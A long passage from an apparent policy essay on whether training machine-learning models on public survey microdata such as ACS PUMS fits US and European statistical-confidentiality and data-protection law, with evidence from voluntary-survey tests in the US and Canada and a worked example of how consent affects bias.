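If a researcher trains two classifiers on ACSIncome and compares their error rates for Black and white people, the training estimates how income varies with age, schooling and occupation across more than a million rows. Economists do much the same, with fewer parameters, when they fit wage equations, which are uncontroversially statistics. Comparing the classifiers is a little less clearly statistical, because it studies the algorithms rather than the population. CIPSEA covers the development of methods only if they support describing or analysing groups. A better way to estimate poverty rates would clearly qualify, but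 a fairness correction designed for loan approvals is more doubtful because it supports decisions about who gets a loan. Most fairness benchmarks are general enough that "statistical" is the better label, though this is less clear-cut than the datasheets imply.

Suppose a marketing firm trains an income predictor on PUMS and sells its guesses about named customers. The training step is the same as the researcher's, and the firm's profit motive makes no difference. Section 8(b) expressly allows the Bureau to supply data to private persons, and the Bureau tells CPS respondents that businesses use the data. The purpose changes when the firm runs the model on a customer, because it is then estimating a characteristic of one identified person, which is not a statistical purpose under CIPSEA. This use also falls outside the statutory definition of a nonstatistical purpose, because the survey rows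 remain anonymous and the customer's details came from the firm's own files.

Finally, a landlord might use a similar model to reject applicants. The definition of a nonstatistical purpose describes this kind of harm, a decision that affects what a particular person can have. Congress drew much the same line in the *Privacy Act*. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' text of the Act, a clause on matching records for statistical projects covers only projects whose data agencies may not use for decisions about specific individuals. A Census Bureau employee who screened tenants with the confidential ACS records would break both Title 13 and CIPSEA.

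The landlord who uses a model trained on the public file is not an officer, employee or agent of the agency, so neither section 9 nor CIPSEA applies to him. The applicant probably never took part in the survey. If the Pennsylvania commuter applied, the landlord would not know that the model was trained on her row. Housing discrimination laws may well protect her, but they would apply equally if the model had been trained on credit bureau data.

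Training a model on survey microdata is therefore usually a statistical use, but applying the model to an individual usually is not. The Census Bureau can truthfully tell people in the ACS letter that it uses their responses only to produce statistics, even though anyone else may use the published responses to build a system that makes decisions about individuals.

### The terms that bind users

The main confidentiality rules bind agencies and the people working for them, so the limits on people who download a file come mostly from terms of use. The Census Bureau's terms of service for its data interface forbid users to identify a person, household or business, whether from the data alone or by combining them with other sources. This ban doesn't restrict the purposes for which the data are used, so the researcher, the marketing firm and the landlord could all comply with it.

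NCHS sets stricter terms for its public files, which may be used only for statistical reporting and analysis and may not be linked with identifiable data from elsewhere. A user who discovers someone's identity by accident must not use it and must tell the agency. A model built on NHANES to set individual insurance premiums would be hard to reconcile with those terms, but the same model built on the ACS PUMS would raise no such problem. This difference has no good justification in principle, since the ACS, unlike NHANES, did not allow respondents to refuse.

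IPUMS, whose terms restrict redistribution, reports that ACS microdata are by far its most used dataset and that researchers commonly use them to study poverty, immigration, disability and family structure. Public files exist to serve such research, but the ACS letter mentions neither these uses nor machine learning. ICPSR's policy on language models covers what researchers may do with the files and does not address what respondents expected.

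Terms of use also get lost when people copy the data. Someone can download ACSIncome from Hugging Face without ever seeing the Census Bureau's terms. Breaking a website's terms is much less serious than the felony a sworn employee would commit by disclosing the same person's answers.

### Federal encouragement of AI use

The notices still mention only schools and unemployment rates, but federal policy has moved towards AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, published guidance on making its open data easier for generative AI systems to use, covering documentation, metadata and file formats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for secure computing environments where AI could work with confidential federal records, and for new rules under CIPSEA to widen access to them.

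The statutes apply most strongly to restricted records. Outsiders who get access as agents may carry out "exclusively statistical activities" and can be imprisoned for wilfully disclosing what they see. Releasing a model trained on confidential ACS answers would arguably count as publication under section 9, so the Bureau would have to ensure that nobody could extract a respondent's record from it. Policy on published data is less settled. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules on disclosure control. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026) attributes an open-ended delay in that year's ACS release to these rules.

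The notices did not change to match. The U.S. Census Bureau's ACS letter dates from February 2025, weeks after the Commerce guidance, so the lack of any mention of AI shows little by itself. But its wording on public release is nearly the same as in Bureau letters from a 2022 filing. The CPS letter is better evidence because it dates from February 2026, half a year after the AI Action Plan. Its confidentiality passage has updated legal citations and a sentence on cybersecurity that were not in the Bureau's 2024 letter, but the letter does not mention AI.

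Congress has started to reconsider the Privacy Act, though mainly because of how the government itself uses data. In March 2025, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts asked for public comment on modernising the law, citing officials' unchecked access to sensitive federal data and advances in technology such as AI. A report followed in February 2026. Lee wrote one of the replies on behalf of the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force, a group of researchers, lawyers and former Census Bureau directors, and objected above all to the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration body, gaining access to agencies' databases and combining them.

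Lee asks Congress to preserve "functional separation", a firm line between statistical and non-statistical uses of government data, and warns against loosening the Act to make sharing between agencies more efficient. In the same reply, Lee recommends techniques for analysing data without pooling them. For example, Estonia's education ministry and tax board used encrypted joint computation to study how education relates to income, because privacy law kept them from sharing records.

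These proposals are sensible for data that the government still holds, but strictly separating uses inside government would not restrict the marketing firm or the landlord, who work from the published file. Lee discusses disclosure control for published statistics at some length, but does not propose telling survey respondents that their records may be published or asking whether they mind.

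## How European and British law treats reuse without consent

US law mostly stops applying to a survey record once nobody can identify the person in it. European law has a similar exemption, but it is harder to qualify for. Until a file qualifies, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of it, and consent is only one of six. The duty falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, whether that is a statistical office, a university or a company. It applies wherever the people in the data live. A laboratory in Berlin that downloads the American PUMS has to consider whether the Pennsylvania commuter's row is personal data, just as it would for a row about a German.

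### Why official surveys rarely rely on consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Consent to a compulsory survey is not freely given. Consent to a voluntary one may not be either, because Recital 43 treats consent as doubtful where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where the controller is a public authority. (Recitals explain a law's articles and guide the courts, but are not themselves binding.) Consent to reuse is also hard to make specific, since a statistical office cannot list analyses that nobody has thought of yet.

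Statistical offices therefore tend to rely on a legal obligation, or on a task in the public interest that national or EU law gives them. Germany's microcensus, which people must answer, has its own statute. The UK's Labour Force Survey is voluntary, but the Office for National Statistics still relies on its public task, so it does not need a household's consent to process the answers. Similarly, a European lawyer would not assume that the people in Adult, by agreeing to an interview, consented to everything that happened to their answers.

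There is a good case for relying on statute instead of consent. If official statistics depended on consent, people could later withdraw their records from the unemployment figures, and those who did would probably not be typical. A statute also receives more scrutiny than most consent forms, because a parliament has to pass it and courts can strike it down, as the German Constitutional Court did with parts of a census law in 1983. The weakness is that legislators authorise the uses they have in mind, and those who set up labour force surveys were not considering whether the records should be used to benchmark classifiers.

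Consent does matter under Regulation 223/2009, the EU's statistics law, which lets offices use confidential answers collected for European statistics only for statistical purposes unless the respondent has unambiguously agreed to another use. The American rule in CIPSEA is similar. The regulation also allows public files of anonymised records and lets researchers apply for more detailed records for scientific work. A machine-learning group would have to describe its project before getting the detailed records, whereas anyone can download folktables without doing so.

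### The presumption in favour of research and statistics

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR forbids controllers to collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. A controller with a new purpose normally has to apply the test in Article 6(4), which covers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the likely consequences for those people and the safeguards in place. A project to train an income classifier on labour survey answers could pass or fail this test. The link between the purposes is loose and respondents would not expect the reuse, but the consequences for any one of them are usually slight.

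Most researchers do not have to apply that test. Under Article 5(1)(b), reuse for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all that the controller use no more data than the work needs. Researchers must use anonymous records if those are enough for the work, and otherwise pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, if those are enough. Folktables would meet the limit on data fairly well, since each task keeps only a small share of the variables.

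The exception settles only the question of purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, stresses in a statement on its draft research guidelines that controllers still need a legal basis. They can skip the compatibility test but must make sure that the basis for the original collection also suits the reuse (EDPB, 2026). A statistical office's public task will usually cover its own methodological work, including experiments with classifiers. A software company that receives the same records has no public task and would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires weighing its own aims against the interests of the people in the data.

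Using data on race or health requires a further justification. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such "special categories" of data unless an exemption applies, and the exemption for research and statistics requires a basis in EU or national law. This rule covers the race column in Adult and the disability column in ACSMobility, so European law makes it hardest to justify using the benchmarks that are most useful for detecting discrimination.

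### When a survey row stops being personal data

None of these rules applies to anonymous data. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else could identify her, directly or indirectly, by any "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on cost, time and available technology. The recital lists singling a person out as one such means, so a file without names can still be personal data.

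For a long time it was unclear whose means of identifying people determine whether data is personal. Suppose an office replaces names with codes, keeps the key and sends the file to a university. The office can identify everyone in the file, but the university may not be able to. Regulators and courts disagreed about whether such a file was personal data in the university's hands.

The EU Court of Justice considered the question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors after the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that the SRB's privacy notice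 had not mentioned Deloitte.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But it also held that the duty to tell people about the recipients of their data applies when the controller collects the data, and is assessed from the controller's point of view. The SRB knew who the people were and should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

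The first half of the ruling helps machine-learning researchers who receive coded survey records under contract. The second half could matter more to respondents, because it limits what an office can leave out of its notice to them. A European office that collects answers under people's names and plans to pass coded records to outside researchers cannot omit those researchers on the ground that they will not know whose records they have. Under that reading, the ACS letter would be hard to defend, since it mentions neither PUMS nor outside researchers. The ruling concerned a coded file sent to one recipient, so it does not settle what an office must say about a public file that the office itself regards as anonymous, though respondents have at least as much interest in knowing about such a file.

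Public files also get little benefit from the Court's relative approach. When a university receives records under contract, a lawyer can ask what that university knows and is allowed to do. But records that an office puts on a website also reach neighbours, employers and data brokers, so their anonymity depends on what the best-informed recipient can work out. EU case law recognises that data which look impersonal can become personal once they reach someone with the means to identify people. A copy of ACSIncome on Hugging Face would therefore face a stricter test than the same rows on a locked server.

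The EDPB's guidance on how to apply this law is overdue. In April 2026 the EDPB set up a "sprint team" to finish its anonymisation guidelines "by the summer", but they do not seem to have appeared.

### What a trained model is in law

A model trained on personal data is not necessarily personal data itself. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, the Board said that this depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The developer has to document the evidence for this, such as the results of attacks that try to establish whether a given person was in the training data.

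The outcome will depend on the method. Ding and colleagues' boosted trees probably pass, since a single row has so little effect on them. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by looking up the most similar training rows, so it has to store them and would fail if they are personal data. DiffLTM, which generates imitation ACS respondents, is a harder case. The Board requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so the reassuring median that Bhatt and colleagues report would not be enough.

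If the model passes, whether it is also a "statistical result" matters for two reasons. A controller that trains it for statistical purposes benefits from the presumption in Article 5(1)(b), and the use of statistical results is restricted. Recital 162 describes statistical purposes as the processing needed for surveys or for producing statistical results. The result must be aggregate data, not personal data, and nobody may use it or the underlying personal data to support measures or decisions about any particular person.

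A model arguably fits this description, since boosted trees summarise the same relationships as an economist's wage equation. Recital 162 also lets people use statistical results for other purposes, and there is no obvious point at which a summary becomes too complicated to count as one.

However, people usually build classifiers to make predictions about individuals. If a developer intends to score job applicants, training is the first step towards decisions about particular people, and it is hard to see how its purpose could be purely statistical. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, goes further in *Assessment of the first draft*, its analysis of proposed changes to the GDPR. It argues that training is "intrinsically linked" to the purpose for which someone deploys the system, and that controllers who treat training as a separate purpose undermine the whole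 rule.

EDRi's argument works well for a company planning a product, but less well for a benchmark, since Ding and colleagues did not plan to deploy anything. The most sensible reading is that a model can be a statistical result as long as people use it as one. A fairness researcher who uses it to compare error rates stays within recital 162, but a landlord who uses it to screen applicants does not. The recital is wider here than the American statute, because CIPSEA covers decisions about an identifiable respondent, while recital 162 protects any particular person, including a rental applicant who has never answered a survey.

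That protection is hard to enforce against the landlord. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. The Board accepts in Opinion 28/2024 that this can be so even when the developer trained the model on unlawfully processed data. The landlord still needs a legal basis to process the applicant's own details, and Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. But those rules, like US laws on housing discrimination, do not depend on the purpose for which survey respondents gave their answers.

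In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier propose that purpose limitation should apply to trained models as well as to personal data. A developer would have to specify a model's purpose before training, and anyone who used the model later would have to keep to it, even if neither the model nor its training data counted as personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry mainly that a model built for a worthy purpose, such as medical research, can end up with an insurer or an employer, which can use it to infer things about people outside the training data.

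The proposal would suit survey data unusually well, because the original purpose of collection already sets a clear limit. A model trained on answers collected for statistics could be used to study groups and test algorithms, but not to decide who gets a flat. The proposal also addresses harm to groups, which individual consent cannot do.

The practical objections are serious, though. General-purpose models have no single purpose to fix in advance. Model files are as easy to copy as datasets, and nobody can tell from a set of decision trees whether they were trained on data from the ACS or from a credit bureau. A regulator would need some record of where models come from, and European legislators would have to pass a new law, because the GDPR covers only personal data. A ban on certain uses, whatever the training data, might be simpler to enforce and would protect the rejected tenant just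 as well. But it would not keep the implied promise to survey respondents that their answers are for statistics.

### The Board's test for scientific research

Researchers who cannot call their work statistics can often call it research, so a great deal depends on what that word covers. In April 2026 the EDPB adopted draft Guidelines 1/2026 on the subject, about five years after it first announced them, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026). The Board does not offer a definition. It lists six indicators:

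- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can verify, and openness about methods;
- autonomy and independence;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six criteria counts as research unless there is reason to think otherwise. One that misses some can still qualify, but the controller must explain why. *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives more detail. Researchers should have qualifications in the relevant field, but they may work for a company. A drug company's clinical trial can qualify, while a retailer analysing its sales to plan its marketing is clearly not doing research.

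Most published work on folktables should pass. Ding and colleagues stated their methods, released their code and addressed a scientific question, and other researchers have repeated and criticised such experiments. The marketing firm with its income predictor looks much more like the retailer. Corporate laboratories that publish a paper and also put the model into a product are harder to classify. The Board allows commercial interests alongside scientific ones, so the paper probably qualifies, but the product should not qualify on that basis. The six indicators include no method for separating the two when one training run serves both.

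The Board also explains how people can consent to future research projects that are not yet known. Under "broad consent", they agree to the use of their data within an area of research, which must be more specific than "scientific research purposes". The Board's examples, cited by Hogan Lovells, are medical research in oncology and sociological research in criminology. Because people are agreeing to something vague, researchers have to compensate with measures such as publishing details of each project as it starts, putting a time limit on the consent or setting up an oversight body that includes participants.

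By that standard, a respondent's consent to "research on work and income" would have covered economists who study wages, but probably not computer scientists who use her row to compare two fairness algorithms, because their field is machine learning. The European rule thus supports the doubt about whether a CPS interview in 1994 could amount to consent to the later uses of the Adult dataset.

Under "dynamic consent", researchers ask participants again as each new project becomes known, and they can combine this with broad consent. The Board considers dynamic consent most suitable where researchers stay in touch with participants for a long time. The Fragile Families Study could use it, and so could the CPS while it is still interviewing a household, but the ACS contacts most households only once. Dynamic consent does not work for a public file, because the office does not know who has downloaded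 the data or what they are doing with it.

Notifying people matters more when a survey does not rest on consent. The Board expects controllers to tell people before using their data for a new research purpose, but it accepts that contacting everyone individually may be impracticable. According to Hogan Lovells, controllers should keep channels of communication open where they can foresee later research, and otherwise use indirect means that are likely to reach people. Statistical offices can foresee later research better than most controllers. People's rights to have their data erased or to object to its use are narrower when the purpose is research.

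The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 25 June 2026, and the Board does not seem to have adopted a final version since.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Board is also writing its guidance while legislators reconsider the law it interprets. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data. The proposal would have amended the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. It would also have made research and statistics compatible with the original purpose "independent of" the test in Article 6(4).

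The proposal's third relevant change would give the GDPR its first definition of scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development and demonstration. The research must add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet ethical standards. A commercial interest does not disqualify it. Unlike the Board, the Commission did not ask for independence or for results that others can check.

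The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, deleted the new definitions of both personal data and research in their first compromise draft. EDRi welcomed this and argued against restoring either. Its main objection to the new definition of personal data was that the same dataset would be personal data for one organisation and not for the next one in the chain, so people's protection would depend on who held their records. EDRi also argued that the Commission had turned *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling on particular facts, into a general rule. It warned that a wider definition of research would automatically widen every exemption that depends on it, and that companies could present AI development as science to benefit from those exemptions.

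EDRi is right that the Commission left out an important part of the ruling. The Court considered the controller's position as well as the recipient's, and the controller's duties still applied. The concern about chains is also realistic for survey files, given how easily copies of ACSIncome and Adult have spread. EDRi is less convincing when it reads the Council's deletion of the words "independent of" as meaning that researchers must still satisfy the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The GDPR already contains an exception for research and statistics, and the Board, which has no obvious interest in weakening the law, reads that exception as removing the need for the test.

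The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), then brought back a definition of research in a different form. It requires research to be autonomous and independent, to follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, and to produce verifiable and transparent results. This is much closer to the Board's six indicators. A recital allows private bodies to carry out such research, but the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) and other business federations complain in a joint paper that the definition "would effectively prevent companies from relying on the exception". That seems exaggerated given the recital, though a company that keeps its methods secret would struggle to meet the definition.

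The June draft also covers recipients who pass on pseudonymised data in which they cannot identify anyone. If it "cannot be ruled out" that the next recipient has or could get the means to identify people, both the transfer and that recipient's use would count as processing personal data. Someone who posted coded survey records on a public website could hardly rule this out for every visitor. The rule would therefore make it risky to repost a file that was safe only because its original recipient could not identify anyone in it.

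In June a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech technology association AAVIT, and the Council took the Digital Omnibus proposal off its agenda. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

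The Council's position is more permissive towards AI in other respects, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), criticises it for opening up personal data for training. One change would permit special categories of data that end up in a training set incidentally, if the developer has tried to keep them out. This would not help fairness benchmarks, which include race and disability columns deliberately. They would benefit more from the Commission's suggestion that detecting and removing bias can count in a developer's favour when the developer relies on legitimate interests.

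The European Parliament has yet to agree its position. Its two lead negotiators kept most of the Commission's research definition in a joint draft in June, but then proposed competing versions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, bases hers on the OECD's definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. According to Wyber, some other members would confirm that training and testing AI systems can count as research, while others would exclude it. The privacy group noyb examined more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament.

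Research funders would prefer a test based on method. Their statement of 27 November 2026, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, welcomes the progress in the Council's text but asks for a definition that clearly includes exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results. Much benchmarking is one or the other. On 7 December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The confederation is lobbying for changes to the package, so it is not neutral, but a delay would be unsurprising. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the existing GDPR applies.

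### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The EU is still debating what counts as scientific research, but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines it as any research "that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. The definition expressly includes technological development and demonstration.

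| Text | Must research be independent? | Must others be able to check it? | Can it be commercial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| EDPB draft guidelines, April 2026 | Counts in favour | Counts in favour | Yes |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Private bodies may carry it out |

A fairness benchmark built on survey records would probably qualify under all four. A company that trains a model on the same records for a product and publishes nothing might be able to describe that work as scientific in Britain, but the Council's draft would rule that out.

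The Act also makes the substance of recital 162 binding, but in a narrower form. Processing counts as statistical only if the result is aggregate data that are not personal, and if the controller does not use the data or the result to support decisions about a person to whom the data relate. The European recital protects anyone, whereas the British rule protects only the people in the dataset and restricts only the controller who processed their data. It would not restrict a landlord who got a finished model from somebody else, or protect an applicant who had never taken part in the survey.

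The Act recognises consent to an area of research, much like the Board's broad consent, when nobody can fully identify the purposes in advance. It also relaxes the duty to notify people of later research or statistical use where telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

Under the Act, reuse for research and statistics is compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards are in place. This rule does not cover data originally collected on the basis of consent, which the controller will generally need fresh consent to reuse. Someone who agreed to a university study therefore has more say over later uses than someone who had to fill in the census. Respondents to the Labour Force Survey have no more say than census respondents, even though the survey is voluntary, because the Office for National Statistics never relied on their consent.

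## Experiments and opinion surveys on respondents' willingness

The practical case for relying on statutes instead of consent depends on how many people would refuse and how much they differ from those who agree. The United States and Canada have both tried making a compulsory survey optional. Their results are the best available guide to how a consent requirement could harm the data, although neither country was testing consent to reuse.

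### The 2003 test of a voluntary American Community Survey

In late 2002, Congress asked the Census Bureau to test what would happen if people could decline the American Community Survey. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) describes the test. The Bureau divided its March and April 2003 samples, about 140,000 addresses, among four sets of letters. Three-quarters of the addresses got one of two versions that described the survey as voluntary, and the rest got one of two that described it as mandatory. The main results concern the 51,712 addresses that received the Bureau's standard voluntary wording.

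Only the mail stage had a comparison group from the same months. Interviewers who phoned or visited the remaining households treated the survey as voluntary for everyone, because the Bureau thought it too risky to run two sets of rules at once. For those stages, Griffin and colleagues had to compare the results with those from March and April 2002, when the survey was mandatory.

| | Mandatory, 2002 | Voluntary, 2003 |
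|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by mail | 59.5% | 38.8% |
| Cooperation by telephone | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Cooperation with a visiting interviewer | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Share of the initial sample interviewed | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Final response rate, weighted | Nearly 98% | About 93% |

Among households that received the usual mandatory letter in 2003, 57.3% cooperated by mail. The voluntary wording therefore lowered mail cooperation by 18.5 percentage points, a better estimate than the 20.7 points from the comparison with 2002. The U.S. Census Bureau later cautioned in its *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* that the test "was not a randomized experiment". This limitation matters most for the telephone and visit stages, where the two groups were surveyed a year apart.

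The last two rows of the table differ so much because of how the Bureau follows up with addresses that have not replied. A visit costs about ten times as much as a mail or telephone interview, so interviewers visited only one in three of these addresses, and each was given triple weight. This kept the weighted response rate high, but the Bureau got about a sixth fewer interviews. To make up for this, it would have needed to start with 3.7 million addresses a year instead of 3 million. Griffin and colleagues put the extra cost at $59.2 million or more a year, on top of $155 million. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives a later estimate of $66.5 million, as of the 2011 fiscal year.

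Mail cooperation fell by about a third both in areas where people usually respond well and in areas where they don't. White households shifted most towards visits, but the Bureau already had trouble reaching Black and Hispanic households without a visit. Among Black households, the share of data that came in by mail or telephone fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. People who took part were as forthcoming as before, answering over 94% of the required questions under either system.

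Most people who ignored the voluntary letter were not firmly against taking part, since the great majority of those whom interviewers later visited agreed. A consent rule that treats silence as refusal would therefore lose far more records than one that requires asking people in person. But a visit from an interviewer also puts some pressure on people to agree, so the higher agreement rate is not obviously the better measure of what people want.

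The extra $59.2 million is the cost of making the whole survey voluntary, as some members of Congress have proposed. Asking only for consent to publication could cost much less. If the ACS form had a box for refusing inclusion in PUMS, the Bureau could still use everyone's answers for its tables, and only the public file would shrink. The 2003 test did not measure how many people would tick such a box.

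The test is also more than 20 years old. The ACS response rate fell from 95% in 2000 to 85% in 2023, even though answering is still compulsory, according to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*. A voluntary ACS might get a lower response rate today than it did in 2003.

### Canada's voluntary survey of 2011

In 2006, one in five Canadian households had to complete the long census form, which covers subjects such as occupation and education, and about 94% responded. In 2010, the government decided to replace the form with a voluntary National Household Survey. Post (2013) explains in *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey* that the decision came after the field tests for the next census, so Statistics Canada had no data from which to predict the response.

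Statistics Canada sent the new survey to one household in three. Its *National Household Survey* response tables show that 68.6% of sampled households returned it, or 77.2% after weighting for the extra effort put into a subsample of those that had not replied. The unweighted rate ranged from 60.4% in Prince Edward Island to 83.9% in the Northwest Territories. Canada's chief statistician pointed out in testimony on openparliament.ca that the bigger sample brought in more respondents than in 2006.

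A bigger sample replaces lost respondents but does not correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Post could measure some of those differences because the short census form was still compulsory, so Statistics Canada knew the name, age and sex of people in households that had declined the voluntary survey. It matched about 73% of the people in the 2011 census to their 2006 records, so it could look up what many of those households had reported on that year's compulsory long form.

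After the usual weighting corrections, Post found that most errors for the largest birthplace groups were small. The survey overestimated the number of people born in Canada by 0.3% and in India by 1.9%, and underestimated the number born in the United Kingdom and Ireland by 1.0%. But it overestimated the number born in the Philippines by 8.1%, and the cause is uncertain. Post could check only characteristics that stay fixed or change predictably, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error in characteristics such as occupation. The method also excluded anyone who had arrived in Canada since 2006.

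The damage was worse for small places. Post found that bias rose with nonresponse across municipalities, and Statistics Canada withheld results for a significant share of them, mostly small and often rural. Lowenthal writes in *Lessons from North of the Border* that three-quarters of Canadian localities got usable data, compared with 97% under the compulsory form. Lowenthal was campaigning against a bill to make the ACS optional and warned that much of the rural United States would disappear from the statistics. The worry is reasonable because the Bureau already has to pool five years of answers for small counties.

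Statistics Canada did not ask the people who had declined for permission to link their records. Post describes the permission as "largely implicit" in the questionnaire, which told people that the agency could use their data to improve its processes. An internal committee reviews each proposed linkage. The agency reused people's compulsory answers to study their refusal to answer voluntary questions. This research would be hard to do any other way, because asking for consent would exclude many of the people the researchers needed to study.

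Advisor.ca's *2016 census generates best response since 1666* (2016) reports that 97.8% of households completed the long form in 2016, when Canada made it compulsory again. The drop of about 25 points in 2011 and the full recovery in 2016 are hard to explain by anything except the legal duty to answer, although the 2011 change was not an experiment and other things could have affected response that year.

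### What changes people's answers to a consent request

People who worry about privacy may still fill in the form. Fobia, Holzberg and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns Study Plan*, summarise two studies by the survey methodologist Eleanor Singer and colleagues that compared attitudes with behaviour. After the 1990 US census, interviewers asked a national sample about privacy and confidentiality, and the researchers checked whether each household had returned its census form. Privacy concerns explained only about 1.5% of the variation in returns after adjustment for demographic differences. The figure was almost the same in a study after the 2000 census, although people had become more worried about agencies sharing data. The census is compulsory, however, so some worried people may have answered only because they had to.

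Singer also tested consent requests in a 1978 experiment, varying how much interviewers told people about the questions, what they promised about confidentiality and whether they asked for a signature. Only the request for a signature significantly reduced the response rate, while the promise of confidentiality mattered mainly for sensitive questions. In later work with Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, she found that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part, apparently because people then expected sensitive questions. The Census Bureau could therefore lose some respondents by adding a long passage on public files and disclosure control to its letters, even if the passage were reassuring.

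Support also depends on the reason given for reuse. Fobia and colleagues describe a 2011 Census Bureau survey on using existing government records in the census, which randomly divided people into three groups. One group heard that using records would reduce the $10 billion cost of a census, another heard that it would save people effort, and the third heard neither argument. Both arguments raised support, but the cost argument raised it more.

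Support also varied with the type of record. Half of respondents were comfortable with the Bureau taking basic details such as age and race from tax returns, but only 25% were comfortable with it using credit bureau data and 22% with it using medical records. Most respondents (65%) were unwilling to let the Bureau use their Social Security numbers to get such details from other agencies. Respondents were answering a telephone interviewer's questions about a hypothetical plan, so their answers did not affect how their records were used.

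Requests to link survey answers with government records come closer to a real decision about reuse. A survey may ask, for example, whether researchers can add a respondent's employment history to her answers, and they don't if she refuses. Fobia and colleagues report that consent rates for such requests have declined. Huang and colleagues found in Taiwan in 2007 that people who were older, poorer, less educated or from a minority were less likely to agree to linkage for research, while men and women did not differ.

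Researchers usually struggle to tell how much such refusals distort the results, because they cannot see the records of people who refused. In 2012, Joseph Sakshaug and Frauke Kreuter measured the distortion in a German labour market survey for which administrative records covered both those who consented and those who refused. Refusals biased only a few of their estimates, and the bias was generally small compared with the errors from people not responding or answering inaccurately. In 2019, they joined Singer and others in testing how best to ask for consent. The request's position in the questionnaire affected the consent rate more than its framing did, and neither had much effect on the bias.

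These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to ask permission, but they concern consent to linkage, not to model training. Linkage reveals more about the respondent, usually to a limited group of researchers who study the subject of the survey. Training a classifier on PUMS adds nothing to the respondent's record, but anyone can do it, for purposes very different from the survey's. Someone could sensibly accept either one and refuse the other, so linkage consent rates can't be used to predict consent to model training.

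### A worked example of consent bias

Suppose that a population has two groups of equal size, with average incomes of $40,000 and $80,000. The true average is $60,000. Suppose also that 60% of the poorer group and 80% of the richer group agree to let their records be published. These rates are invented, but the direction matches the Taiwanese finding on income. The average in the published file is then:

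(0.6 × $40,000 + 0.8 × $80,000) ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = $62,857

The file overstates average income by $2,857, or 4.8%. The poorer group also makes up only 43% of the rows instead of half, so a model trained on the file learns less about them. Other consent rates give different errors:

| Poorer group consents | Richer group consents | Overall consent | Average in the file | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
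| 60% | 80% | 70% | $62,857 | +$2,857 |
| 30% | 40% | 35% | $62,857 | +$2,857 |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | $60,541 | +$541 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | $60,000 | None |

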